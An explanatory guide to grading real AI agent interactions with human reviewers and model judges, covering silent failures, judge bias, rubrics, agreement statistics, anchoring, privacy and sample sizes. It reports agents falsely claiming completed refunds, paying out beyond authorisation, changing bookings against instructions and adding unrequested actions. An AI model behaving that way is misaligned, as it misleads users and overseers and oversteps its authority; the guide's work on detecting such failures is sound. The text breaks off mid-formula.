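# Grading samples of real AI agent interactions with human reviewers and model judges

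## Why real agent interactions are graded, and by whom

Teams grade real interactions to measure how well an AI agent works once the public is using it. A team takes a sample of the agent's finished work, people and language models mark each piece as a success or a failure, and the team computes a success rate with a stated uncertainty. The success rate helps a company decide whether a new version of the agent should replace the old one.

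An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out a task of several steps. Unlike a chatbot that only writes text, it can take actions such as searching a customer's orders or issuing a refund. An interaction is one complete piece of the agent's work, from the user's request to the final result, and the transcript is the record of it. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, a transcript contains the agent's outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. The guide distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, for example, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. A grader needs both, so a useful transcript also stores the final state.

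Companies often release a new version of an agent in stages. In each stage, the new version handles a fixed share of real user requests, and at the end of the stage the team raises, holds or cuts that share. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei et al., 2026) describes a case from Keeta, the food-delivery service of the Chinese company Meituan, where a new support model handles some requests alongside the model it is meant to replace. A candidate version moves up only after offline tests, an online comparison and a person's approval.

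Tests before release are useful and harm no users, but they cover only situations that somebody thought of. At Keeta, a model trained on old transcripts failed in rare situations, and those failures showed up only in live conversations, which were shaped by the model's own behaviour. Many teams have no test set at all. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents for real users, and 75% of them worked without a benchmark, relying on user feedback, comparisons on live traffic and monitoring.

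### Failures that raise no error

In an invented example, a customer tells an online shop's support agent that a blender arrived broken and asks for a refund. The account shows two recent orders, an $80 blender and a $35 kettle. The agent looks up both, then calls the refund function with the kettle's order number. The request and the order are both valid, so the payment service refunds $35 and returns a success code. The agent writes that the refund is on its way, and the customer says thanks and leaves.

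Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter from the company's handbook on running large services, recommends watching four signals above all: latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors and saturation (how close the system is to capacity). All four look normal for the kettle refund. The chapter counts a response with a success code but the wrong content as an error, and adds that only end-to-end tests can detect it. But such a test would have to establish which order this customer meant, which is already grading.

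Researchers have often seen slips of this kind in simulated service desks. For *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark with simulated customers, researchers reviewed 115 transcripts of a retail agent built on GPT-4o, of which 40 had failed. One recurring problem was the kettle fault, where the agent makes the right type of tool call but fills in a wrong value. The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) lists airline agents that paid out more than their instructions authorised, and one that moved return flights to business class when the user had asked for economy. Models have improved a good deal since then, but in Keeta's 2026 tests, model reviewers still confirmed failures in 4.60% of the cases handled by GPT-5.4, the model then in service.

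An agent's failure can look like success from outside. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' claims with database records across 9,876 simulated customer-service transcripts. In 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones, the agent ended by claiming something that had not happened, such as a $686 refund that was not in the records. The figure was 3% in telecom, where the simulated user could check the current state independently. A text-matching rule assigned these labels, and it agreed with a human reader on 91.5% of 200 checked cases. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), each model attempted 50 coding tasks five times. GPT-5 submitted an answer on every attempt at 19 of the tasks but never solved any of them, so a monitor that counted submissions would have given those 19 perfect scores.

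Measuring the content of an agent's answers can reveal faults outside the language model. *FailureAtlas* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes a bug in the software between an application and its model. Two processes each read the same conversation history, added a turn and wrote the history back, so the second erased the first one's addition. The answers got worse as turns disappeared, but every request returned a success code. Pandey and Singh noticed only because a measure of the answers' content dropped. They conclude that the most serious failures in this layer are silent, which is plausible, though three of the five failures in their catalogue are not silent.

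Users will report some of these failures, but not reliably. Anthropic notes that user feedback is sparse, self-selected and skewed towards severe problems. The customer with the blender may find out from a card statement weeks later, or never. *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026) analyses eight weeks of incident reports from a live agent. Thousands of automated tests prevented none of the new kinds of failure, and the best detector was a person reading the output. That is a single system, but it fits the rest of the evidence that a person or model has to read the output for its meaning to find failures of meaning.

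### People and model judges

People set the standard for grading. An interaction is a success if a competent person who knew the facts would agree that the agent did what it should have. But human review is slow. If each transcript takes six minutes to read, which is a guess and probably a low one where money is involved, 20,000 conversations take 2,000 hours, or a week's work for fifty people.

Human reviewers also disagree with each other. In *Agentic Insight Generation in VSM Simulations* (2026), two experts scored the same agent answers on a scale of 0 to 100. Their scores differed by 10.7 points on average, with a correlation of about 0.81. This is decent agreement, but a single grade still depends partly on who gave it.

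A model judge is a language model that reads a transcript and grades it, usually against a rubric, meaning written criteria. The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) writes the ordinary kind as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work being judged, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. This kind of judge does not look for further evidence. If C contains only the chat messages, the blender conversation looks like excellent service, and the judge needs the order list and the refund call to find the mistake.

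Judges are cheap and fast enough to read traffic that no staff could get through. But their errors follow patterns. Advani asked five judge models, under five different prompts, whether agents had completed their tasks. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, none of them got above 0.65 at telling false claims of success from real successes. The judges gave higher marks to transcripts with confident closing language, whatever had actually happened. All five were models from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may well do better, but the direction of the mistake is worth remembering. A person who misreads one transcript may read the next one correctly, whereas a judge that trusts a confident ending will trust it in every conversation it reads. (People have shared blind spots too, and a bad rubric misleads both.)

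### The invented shop in numbers

Suppose the shop has released a new version of its agent, and the new version handles 20,000 conversations a week. Because all the figures are made up, we know the true values, which a real team never does.

| Type of conversation | Per week | True failure rate | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 16,000 | 2% | 320 |
| Account changes | 3,000 | 5% | 150 |
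| Refunds | 1,000 | 12% | 120 |
| All | 20,000 | 2.95% | 590 |

The true success rate is the share of all interactions that would pass careful human grading. Here, 19,410 of the 20,000 interactions would pass, a rate of 97.05%. Refunds account for a twentieth of the interactions but a fifth of the failures.

Nobody will read all 20,000, so suppose that people grade 200 chosen at random. They should find about six failures, but by luck they might find three or nine, and report a failure rate of 1.5% or 4.5%. Sampling error is the gap between a sample's rate and the true rate that arises only from which interactions happened to be chosen. A confidence interval expresses this error as a range, calculated so that over repeated samples it contains the true rate a stated share of the time, usually 95%. Six failures in 200 give a 95% interval of roughly 1.4% to 6.4%. The interval narrows as the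 sample grows, but at this size it is too wide to tell a good week from a bad one.

The shop also has a model judge, and two numbers describe its accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of truly successful interactions that the judge passes, here 0.95. Specificity is the share of truly failed interactions that the judge fails, here 0.80. A false pass is a failed interaction that the judge passes, and a false fail is a successful one that it fails. Over the full week, with rounding, the counts are these:

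| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly successful | 18,440 | 970 (false fails) | 19,410 |
| Truly failed | 118 (false passes) | 472 | 590 |
| Total | 18,558 | 1,442 | 20,000 |

The judge passes 92.8% of the conversations, but the true success rate is 97.05%. It therefore counts more than twice as many failures as there really are. The judge wrongly fails 5% of successes and wrongly passes 20% of failures, and because there are 33 times as many successes, the wrongly failed conversations outnumber the wrongly passed ones. More grading won't help, since the judge has already graded every conversation. Its error is a bias, so a larger sample would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

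The same arithmetic makes a failing verdict unreliable. Of the 1,442 conversations that the judge fails, only 472, about one in three, are real failures. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports the same problem with automatic failure detectors, whose alarms are often wrong when failures are rare. It recommends using such a monitor to rank runs for human review, not to replace the review.

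### A judge for the volume, people for the correction

The small human sample is noisy and the large judged one is biased, so the usual solution is to use both, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The judge grades all or much of the traffic, and people grade a smaller, random part that the judge also grades. The team measures the judge's errors on the part graded by both and uses them to correct the judge's score for the rest. If people pass 97% of that sample and the judge passes 93%, the judge scores about four points too low, and its overall score should be raised by about that much, with an interval that allows for the uncertainty in both sets of grades.

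The conversations that human reviewers read have to be chosen at random. If the shop's reviewers saw only the conversations that the judge failed, they would read 1,442 transcripts and overturn 970 verdicts, but they would miss all 118 false passes. The kettle refund, with its polite and confident ending, is the kind of conversation that the judge might wrongly pass.

In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 74% of deployed systems relied on human checking and 52% on a model judge, though only 31 respondents answered that question. Every team they interviewed that used a model judge also used human checking. Some of these teams sent experts the judge's low-confidence cases and a random sample of its confident ones.

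Keeta's system monitors live conversations without a human-graded sample. An outside model screens the conversations around the clock, and a suspicious case counts as a failure only after further analysis and an independent model review. Failures that the screening misses are never counted, so Jiang and colleagues call the live rate a conservative lower bound. They have not yet reported how it compares with human grades. The rate can be used to detect a decline in performance, but not to determine the true failure rate.

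Commercial monitoring tools supply most of the parts for this kind of grading. In Langfuse's *Evaluate Production Traffic*, a rule combines filters, a sampling rate and one or more evaluators, which may be model judges. People can also review a sample through annotation queues. Grafana's *Set up and monitor online evaluation* describes a similar set-up that can send failed conversations to a review collection and raise an alert when the pass rate falls below a threshold. InfoQ's *Datadog Brings Production Experimentation to AI Agent Observability* (2026) reports that Datadog's new Online Experiments compare agent versions on real traffic. However, an alert on the pass rate uses the judge's uncorrected verdicts. With a 95% threshold, the invented shop would get an alert nearly every week, even though its agent succeeds 97% of the time.

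## Deciding what to grade and getting reliable human grades

The invented shop's success rate of 97.05% depends on several decisions about what to count. If a correct refusal of a refund counted as a failure, or if two conversations about one broken blender counted as one piece of work, the rate for the same week would be different. A team should write down these decisions before grading. Otherwise each reviewer will decide alone, one transcript at a time, and their decisions will differ.

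### What counts as one piece of work

A grade can apply to a single turn, a tool call, an interaction or a whole case. A case includes everything that happens about one problem, even over several conversations. In the kettle refund, two of the agent's three tool calls were correct, so it scores 67% when graded by tool call and zero when graded by interaction. If the customer writes again a week later and gets the right amount, the shop has one failed interaction, one successful interaction and one case that ended well but late.

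Grading small units, such as single tool calls, makes an agent look better at long tasks than it is. An agent that gets each tool call right 99% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets through ten calls without an error only 90% of the time. Grading a whole run as one unit can hide mistakes made along the way. *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which several agents together answered a question correctly, but only after eight wasted search cycles and a check that contradicted its own reasoning. A single grade for the whole run would count it as a success.

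People find it hard to agree on which step made a run fail. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), annotators read long transcripts of failed runs and marked the step where the trouble began. Pairs of annotators who read the same transcript chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and chose steps more than 20 apart 38.1% of the time. The cause of a failure can also come well before its first symptom. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied coding agents that work through a command line. In half of the failed runs, the agent had made the decisive error by step 7, but the median failure became visible only around step 16.

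So the interaction is usually the right unit for a success rate. It is close to what the user experiences, and a reviewer can judge it without first working out which step caused a failure. When an interaction fails, reviewers can still note the faulty step, because engineers will want to know it. The shop can also link conversations about the same order and report how many customers had to contact it again.

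### Outcome grades and process grades

Suppose a user asks an agent to put a product in an online shopping cart. The agent finds the right product, but the site requires a login that the user didn't supply, so the agent stops and says so. The cart is still empty, but the agent made no mistake.

*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives such a run two grades. The outcome grade records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done, and this run fails. The process grade measures how well the agent acted given what it could control, and this run gets full marks. An agent loses process marks for choosing the wrong product, inventing a fact or giving up after one attempt, but not for running into login walls, sold-out products or closed businesses.

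In the invented shop, the two grades work like this:

| What happened | Outcome | Process |
|---|---|---|
| The agent refunds the right order | Pass | Pass |
| The payment service is down; the agent says so and opens a ticket | Fail | Pass |
| The agent refunds the kettle instead of the blender | Fail | Fail |
| The agent guesses the order without checking and happens to be right | Pass | Fail |

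Rosset and colleagues compute the process grade from a list of criteria, each worth some points:

process score = points earned ÷ points available, over the criteria that apply

One of their tasks is to find the price of a window seat on a direct flight between two cities. The agent earned 2 of 2 points for running the search, 7 of 7 for checking that direct flights existed and 1 of 4 for reporting the seat price, so it scored 10/13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flight, the third criterion would not have counted toward the points earned or the points possible, and the agent would have scored 9/9. They also score each criterion on its own, so that the agent doesn't lose points again at every later step for one early mistake.

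Grading on process rather than outcome can greatly change an agent's success rate. When Rosset and colleagues ran their own model judge over GPT-5's attempts at one set of web tasks, it passed 63.5% of them on process and 39.9% on outcome. A company that quoted only the higher figure would mislead its customers, even though the figure is accurate.

The standard used so far, whether the agent did what it should have, doesn't settle how to grade the payment outage. The shop uses the outcome grade for its success rate and records the process grade beside it. It also defines the customer's goal as what the shop's policy allows. An agent therefore passes if it correctly refuses a refund requested six months after the deadline, even if the customer is annoyed. Without that rule, an agent could raise its score by giving money away.

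### Pass marks, side effects and late results

Pass or fail is a better main grade than a score on a scale, because reviewers use scales differently. Rosset and colleagues had two people score each of about a hundred transcripts for process on a scale from 0 to 1, and the two scores differed by 0.21 on average. When the scores were converted to pass or fail at a threshold of 0.8, the graders agreed less than they did on a direct yes-or-no question about the same thing. A threshold also makes small differences matter. The flight search above scored 0.77, so it just fails. Calculating sensitivity and specificity requires pass-or-fail grades too. Points remain useful for finding out what went wrong.

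Reviewers need a "cannot tell" option as well as pass and fail. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*) re-examined 150 runs that automatic checkers had marked as failures. In 3.3% of them, the recorded evidence was not enough to tell whether the agent had failed, and in another 4.7% the task was broken. If the shop's reviewers pass 190 of 200 conversations, fail 6 and cannot decide on 4, the pass rate is between 95% and 97%, before accounting for sampling error. Dropping the 4 would hide that uncertainty, and undecided conversations are rarely typical of the rest.

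An agent may also do things nobody asked for. In one of Rosset and colleagues' examples, a user wanted a comparison of shipping costs and the agent also put the product in the cart. They fail nearly all such runs on outcome and deduct process points according to how serious the effect was. The shop could fail any interaction that leaves the customer with something to undo. An unwanted newsletter subscription would fail this test, but looking at one order too many would not, because there is nothing to undo. A rubric written from the customer's request cannot list every possible side effect, so reviewers should compare the account before and after the conversation.

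Some failures take time to appear. Suppose that of the shop's 120 failed refunds in a week, 90 show up in the records the same day. Another 20 appear within two weeks, when a bank rejects a payment or a promised replacement never ships, and the last 10 take longer. The refund failure rate is then 9% on the day, 11% after two weeks and 12% in the end. If the shop compares last month's final rate for the old version with this week's same-day rate for the new one, the new version looks three points better even if the two are identical.

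The shop can fix this by giving both versions the same waiting time. It can't wait two weeks for records during a one-week rollout stage, so it grades on the records available after, say, 24 hours. When late failures arrive, it reports them separately and leaves the original grades unchanged.

### Reading transcripts before fixing the rubric

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar and colleagues, 2024) found that writing the rubric before grading doesn't work well. It studied nine experienced developers who graded a language model's outputs while setting up automatic checks. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they had to grade some to find out what their criteria were; one said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

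Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift and saw two forms of it. Some developers added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted an existing one. For example, two developers checking that a model had extracted only proper nouns first failed outputs containing any word that wasn't a proper noun, but later wanted to pass outputs in which most of the words were proper nouns. One developer twice gave a bad grade to an output that seemed fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

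More practice might not fix this. Shankar and colleagues suspect that criteria never settle fully, because they depend on the model's behavior, which changes with each new model. They suggest regrading, as teachers do when they revise a marking scheme after reading some of the essays.

Criteria drift may reflect real refinements, or people may simply be reacting to the particular outputs in front of them. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) found similar shifts and raised the question of how much each contributed. In the proper-noun example, the strict rule may have been silly, or the developers may have got used to a fault. A fair test is whether the team would have accepted the new rule before it saw the agent's work. In the shop, the person who owns the refund policy, and who does no grading, could approve each change.

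Two or three people might read fifty transcripts without a rubric and note the first thing that went wrong in each. They then group the notes, draft a rubric from the groups and try it on new transcripts. Models can also draft rubrics, but people have to check them. Fifty random conversations from the shop would contain only one or two failures, so the readers should add some refunds, complaints and conversations that the model judge marked as failures. These extra transcripts must not count toward the success rate, because they aren't a random sample.

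Changing a grading rule partway through a round can make it look as if the agent has changed. Suppose reviewers are halfway through 200 conversations when they decide that the agent must always say when a refund will arrive, and 2% of otherwise good conversations leave this out. The failure rate rises from about 3% in the first hundred to about 5% in the second, even though the agent is the same. The reviewers can either regrade the first hundred under the new rule or save the rule for the next round. During a rollout, both versions of the agent need grades under the same edition of the rubric, so the shop should store the edition number with every grade.

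### The grading procedure

New reviewers start with training cases whose grades the team has already agreed on. Rosset and colleagues gave their outside annotators ten such cases. For the shop, a good set would include the kettle refund, the payment outage, the correct refusal and the unwanted newsletter, because reasonable people differ on those. Training cases should not count towards the results. Dong and colleagues used eight transcripts to settle their labels and left them out of the analysis.

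For each conversation, the reviewer sees the transcript, the order records before and after, and the relevant policy, but should not see which version of the agent was used. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that users' ratings of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. To get independent ratings, its researchers hid the model's identity, what the original users had heard about it, and the model judge's scores. A shop employee who has heard for a month how good the new version is will probably grade it generously. The simplest protection is to remove version labels and shuffle the two versions' conversations together, although reviewers may still recognize a version with a distinctive style.

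Reviewers should also point to evidence. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), a study of how to locate errors in long agent transcripts, required annotators to give a short reason that cited the transcript, and rejected vague complaints, such as saying the agent seemed off-track. A reason that cites the transcript takes a minute to write and makes later disputes much easier to settle.

Two people should independently grade part of the sample. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), a study of agents that operate desktop software, a second annotator labelled 30% of the transcripts from three agents, and a third person resolved the disagreements. The part graded twice has to include conversations that the first reviewer passed, so that the second reviewer can catch failures the first one missed.

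When reviewers disagree, the final label can come from a majority vote or from another person who reviews the evidence. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people labelled each of 536 failed runs by teams of agents, and a fourth reviewed the evidence and wrote the final label. The first three split two to one on 214 runs. The fourth kept the majority's label in 124 of those, took the minority's in 48 and wrote a new one in 42. The fourth also changed 23 of the 210 labels on which all three had agreed. The fourth person wasn't necessarily right, but these results suggest that a majority vote would leave many disputed runs with labels that someone reviewing the evidence would change.

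Reviewers for *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examined agents in industrial workflows, needed roughly 8 to 12 minutes per transcript, so the earlier guess of six minutes for the shop was low. At ten minutes per reading, it takes about 43 hours to read 200 conversations and then read 60 of them a second time.

### Measuring agreement when failures are rare

Suppose that two of the shop's reviewers, A and B, both grade the same 200 conversations, with these results:

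| | B passes | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A passes | 192 | 3 | 195 |
| A fails | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 195 | 5 | 200 |

They agree on 194 of 200 conversations, or 97%. But two people who passed nearly everything without reading would also agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this. It compares the observed agreement, p_o, with the agreement expected by chance, p_e:

κ = (p_o − p_e) ÷ (1 − p_e)

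Each reviewer passes 97.5% of the conversations and fails 2.5%. If their verdicts were unrelated, both would pass a conversation 0.975 × 0.975 = 95.06% of the time, and both would fail it 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.06% of the time. Chance agreement is therefore 95.1%, and kappa is (0.970 − 0.951) ÷ (1 − 0.951), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance.

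With equal numbers of passes and fails, the same 97% agreement would give a kappa of 0.94. When failures are rare, kappa can be negative. If A and B had each failed three conversations, but never the same one, they would still agree 97% of the time, and kappa would be −0.02.

The low kappa is partly due to the reviewers and partly due to the statistic. The reviewers in the table do disagree about failures. When one found a failure, the other confirmed it only 40% of the time, where one might hope for 70% or 80%. This share is worth reporting next to kappa because it is easier to understand. But kappa also falls as failures become rarer, even when the reviewers are just as careful. Suppose two reviewers each catch 90% of failures and wrongly fail 1% of successes, with independent mistakes. If half of all conversations fail, the reviewers agree 90% of the time and have a kappa of 0.80. If only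 3% fail, their agreement rises to 97.5%, but their kappa drops to 0.65.

Real studies show the same pattern. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair*, the annotators agreed on 98.6% of one agent's runs, with a kappa of 0.86, and on 97.7% of another's, with a higher kappa of 0.88. Luan and colleagues report 89.9% agreement between pairs of annotators on the main type of failure, with a kappa of only 0.62. (They used Fleiss' kappa, a relative of Cohen's for more than two graders.) Comparing kappas from different projects therefore tells you little unless failures are about equally common in both.

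Kappa is also unstable in small samples. If both graders had marked one of the six disputed conversations in the table as a failure, kappa would have risen from 0.38 to 0.53. An overlap of 60 conversations would contain about two failures, which is far too few for a useful kappa, so the shop should pool several weeks of conversations before computing it.

Krippendorff's alpha can be used when there are several graders, when some graders skip some samples, or when grades are on a scale. It equals 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is lower when failures are rare, in the same way.

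### How often human grades are wrong

Agent transcripts are hard to read mainly because they are long. For *SearchAuditor*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 1,243 failed runs by agents that search the web. The average transcript had 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (word fragments), about the length of a short novel, and three quarters of it was material returned by the agents' tools. A model suggested where to look, and only one annotator reviewed each transcript, so we don't know how often a second would have agreed.

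In a study by Luan and colleagues, all three initial annotators fully supported the final label in only 34.89% of cases, and none of them did in 18.66%. The standard was strict because all four parts of a label had to match. The annotators also already knew that the runs had failed, so these figures reflect the difficulty of identifying why a run failed, which is harder than judging whether it failed. For *TRAJDEBUG*, three annotators looked for the critical error in each of 110 failed coding runs, and in 24 runs no two of them chose the same step. The researchers excluded those 24 runs when they measured agreement, so the reported agreement is higher than it would be across all 110.

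Zhao and colleagues report much higher agreement on command-line coding agents, with kappas between 0.78 and 0.94 for their main labels. But the two annotators were reviewing labels drafted by Claude Opus 4.6, so they may have agreed partly because they both started from the same drafts.

Reviewers who agree with each other can still be wrong. AgentRewardBench contains 1,302 web-agent transcripts graded by experts, who agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. Rosset and colleagues had an expert re-read 30 of the runs those graders had marked as successes, and the expert judged 8 of them to be failures. In one, the agent was supposed to open the item whose picture showed a desktop screenshot, but it chose one showing a phone screenshot. Because the sample was only 30 runs, the true share of failures among the runs marked as successes could be anywhere from about 14% to 44%. Some of the disagreement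 also comes from stricter guidelines in the second review rather than mistakes by the original graders.

Human reviewers seem to err toward passing interactions that failed. A reviewer who reads a long and mostly sensible transcript tends to give credit for the sensible part. If the shop's reviewers missed one failure in five and made no other mistakes, they would report a success rate of 97.6% instead of 97.05%. They would also record a false fail whenever the judge caught a failure they had missed.

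### Drafts written by models

One response is to have a model read the transcript first and give the reviewer a draft verdict. This might save time, but the evidence is mixed. In a small experiment for *AnnoABSA* (2026), a tool for labelling opinions in text, suggestions cut the average time per example from 34.8 to 24.2 seconds. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found no time saving. Neither experiment used agent transcripts, where a draft could help more by pointing to the right passage among thousands of lines.

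The danger is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Schroeder and colleagues measured it with 410 online workers, who labelled the themes in excerpts from community conversations. Five people read each excerpt, and some groups saw labels suggested by GPT-4. The majority of the five agreed with 40% of GPT-4's labels when the group hadn't seen the suggestions, and with 81% to 87% when it had.

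Showing reviewers a model judge's suggestions can inflate its score when their labels are then used to check it. Schroeder and colleagues treated the workers' labels as the correct answers and scored GPT-4 against them on F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The same GPT-4 labels scored 0.47 against the workers who had labelled alone and 0.79 against the workers who had seen its suggestions. Suggestions also make reviewers agree with each other more, so a high kappa no longer shows that they read carefully.

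These were hard questions of interpretation, put to non-specialists, and the model is an old one. Whether a refund went to the right order is a simpler question, but anchoring also appears in tasks with a right answer. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from tables in company reports. People who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error accepted more wrong figures. Bonus payments for accuracy made no consistent difference, while people who were sceptical of AI caught more errors. A grading form that asks for an explanation only when the reviewer disagrees with the draft, or only when an interaction fails, therefore encourages reviewers to accept the draft or pass the interaction, so both verdicts should take the same effort.

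Rosset and colleagues made the closest measurement for agent transcripts. Their outside annotators first graded 106 web tasks without help, then saw the judge's verdict and reasoning and could change their grades. They changed 34 outcome grades (16.6%). Of these changes, 33 moved towards the judge's verdict, and 31 of those turned a success into a failure. Many were probably real corrections. For example, one annotator had given an agent credit for finding a list of maps, and noticed only on the second look that the agent had never given the list to the user. But the experiment doesn't show how many changes were corrections and how many were deference to the judge, because no comparison group took a second look without seeing the verdict.

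The paper's main claim is that the judge agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. For these tasks, the claim holds only for the grades that annotators gave after seeing the judge's output. The judge's kappa was 0.39 against their unaided outcome grades, well below the 0.57 between annotators, and 0.63 against their later grades. Raw agreement between annotators rose from 79.6% to 82.5% in the later grades, but their kappa fell from 0.57 to 0.53 because successes had become rarer, which increased chance agreement.

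*TRAJDEBUG* offers a weaker check. Its annotators saw drafts from three models, and their final labels matched each model's draft 31% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and the type of task. So the annotators did not simply copy one model, but because nobody labelled the same transcripts without drafts, the figures don't show how much the drafts influenced the labels.

It is safest for reviewers to grade alone and record their grades before they see anything from the model judge. The team then keeps both the first grade and any later one. When the reviewer and the judge disagree, a third person reads both arguments without knowing which came from the model. That person should also check some conversations on which the reviewer and the judge agreed, to catch mistakes that both made.

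Models can also help reviewers without offering a verdict. For *LongRCA Bench*, a model wrote factual summaries of each part of a transcript to help annotators navigate it, and the annotators assigned blame themselves. In the shop, a summary could list every order the agent opened and every payment it made. A reviewer would see the kettle's order number next to a complaint about a blender and would have to work out what that meant.

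### Handling users' private data

Human grading means that strangers read what customers wrote. A support conversation may contain a name, an address and part of a card number, and sometimes details nobody asked for, such as an illness that explains a late return. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires companies to use no more personal data than they need for their purpose, and to keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary. Those two rules are also a sensible starting point where the regulation doesn't apply.

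Software can remove names, addresses and numbers before a reviewer opens the transcript, but careless redaction destroys evidence. If it replaces every order number with the same word, the reviewer can't see that the agent in the kettle example looked up one order and refunded another. The software should write "order 1" and "order 2", consistently through the transcript and the account records, and leave products and prices unchanged. Redaction software also misses things, especially in screenshots and free text, so the shop should still treat redacted transcripts as confidential. If a conversation is too personal to redact, a small internal group can grade it, because the sample would no longer be random if it were left out.

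Reviewers should be able to open only the conversations assigned to them and should not be able to download them. The system should log each access. An outside grading firm needs a contract with the same limits, and so does the company that runs the model judge, since it also receives the transcripts.

Deletion is harder to arrange because reviewers need old transcripts when failures surface late or the rubric changes. The shop might keep redacted transcripts for 90 days, long enough for a two-week wait and one round of regrading. It would then delete the text and keep only the conversation type, agent version, grades and rubric version. It couldn't regrade those conversations after that, so it would have to compare results under the old and new rubrics before the deadline. It can keep training cases longer if someone rewrites them as invented conversations with the same fault.

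## How many interactions to review

Once the shop has a rubric and reviewers who apply it consistently, it has to decide how many conversations they will read. The calculations below assume that people do all the grading, that they grade correctly, and that they read a simple random sample, in which every conversation is equally likely to be chosen. Later sections explain how the calculations change if the shop reviews refunds at a higher rate than questions or adds a model judge.

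### The margin of error

Suppose that a share p of the n conversations in a sample are failures. The standard error is the typical distance between the sample's rate and the true rate:

SE = √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

The textbook 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the sample's rate. With 400 reviews and a failure rate of 2.95%, the standard error is √(0.0295 × 0.9705 ÷ 400), or 0.85 percentage points, so the margin is about 1.7 points either way. To find the number of reviews for a chosen margin d, the shop can turn the formula around:

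n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

A margin of one point needs 3.84 × 0.0286 ÷ 0.0001, or about 1,100 reviews. At ten minutes per transcript, the cost rises quickly:

| Reviews | Margin around 2.95% | Reading time |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±3.3 points | 17 hours |
| 400 | ±1.7 points | 67 hours |
| 1,100 | ±1.0 point | 183 hours |
| 4,400 | ±0.5 points | 733 hours |

Halving the margin of error requires reviewing four times as many interactions. The formula also requires an estimate of the failure rate before grading starts, and last month's rate will usually do. If the shop plans for a 2% failure rate and the actual rate is 4%, its margin will be about 1.4 times as wide as it expected.

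In the top row of the table, the margin of 3.3 points around 2.95% gives an interval from −0.4% to 6.3%. The lower end is impossible, because a failure rate can't be negative.

### Why the textbook interval fails near zero

The textbook interval assumes that sample rates follow a bell curve around the true rate and that the sample's own rate is good enough for computing the standard error. Both approximations are poor when failures are few. If reviewers find no failures in 20 transcripts, p and the standard error are both zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, even though the agent's true failure rate could be above zero. With one, two or three failures, the lower limit falls below zero at every sample size in the table.

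Statisticians who work on language models disagree about how much this matters. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the textbook formula for tests with many questions. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) accepts it for thousands of questions but not for a few hundred or fewer. In its simulations with 100 questions and true scores spread evenly between 0% and 100%, 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

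Rare failures make the problem worse. With 50 reviews a week, the shop would find no failures in 22% of weeks, and in those weeks the textbook interval would miss the true rate. Overall, the interval would contain the true rate in about 77% of weeks. The number of failures matters more than the number of reviews, so a sample of 400 with 12 failures is still small for this purpose.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. The Wilson interval includes every candidate rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, where each candidate supplies its own standard error. A candidate rate of 2% has a standard error above zero even if the sample contained no failures, so the interval cannot collapse. With z = 1.96, its two limits are:

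(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 failures in 400 reviews, the Wilson interval is 1.7% to 5.2%, while the textbook formula gives 1.3% to 4.7%. The Wilson interval extends further above the observed 3% than below it, because a small count is more likely to have come from a higher rate than the bell curve suggests. When the shop has 50 reviews in a week, the Wilson interval would contain the true rate 94% of the time. The free Python library SciPy computes it in one line, so there is little reason to use the textbook formula except for planning.

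In *ANCHOR*, Wei, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had people check 100 runs by agents that operate desktop software, and the paper's automatic verifier agreed with the people on 87. The reported 95% interval for the agreement rate is 79.0% to 92.2%, which matches the Wilson formula. Even after 100 reviews, the verifier's error rate could be anywhere from about one in thirteen to one in five.

### When reviewers find no failures

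If the true failure rate is p and conversations are independent, the chance that n reviews contain no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest rate that a clean sample leaves plausible is the one at which such luck would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

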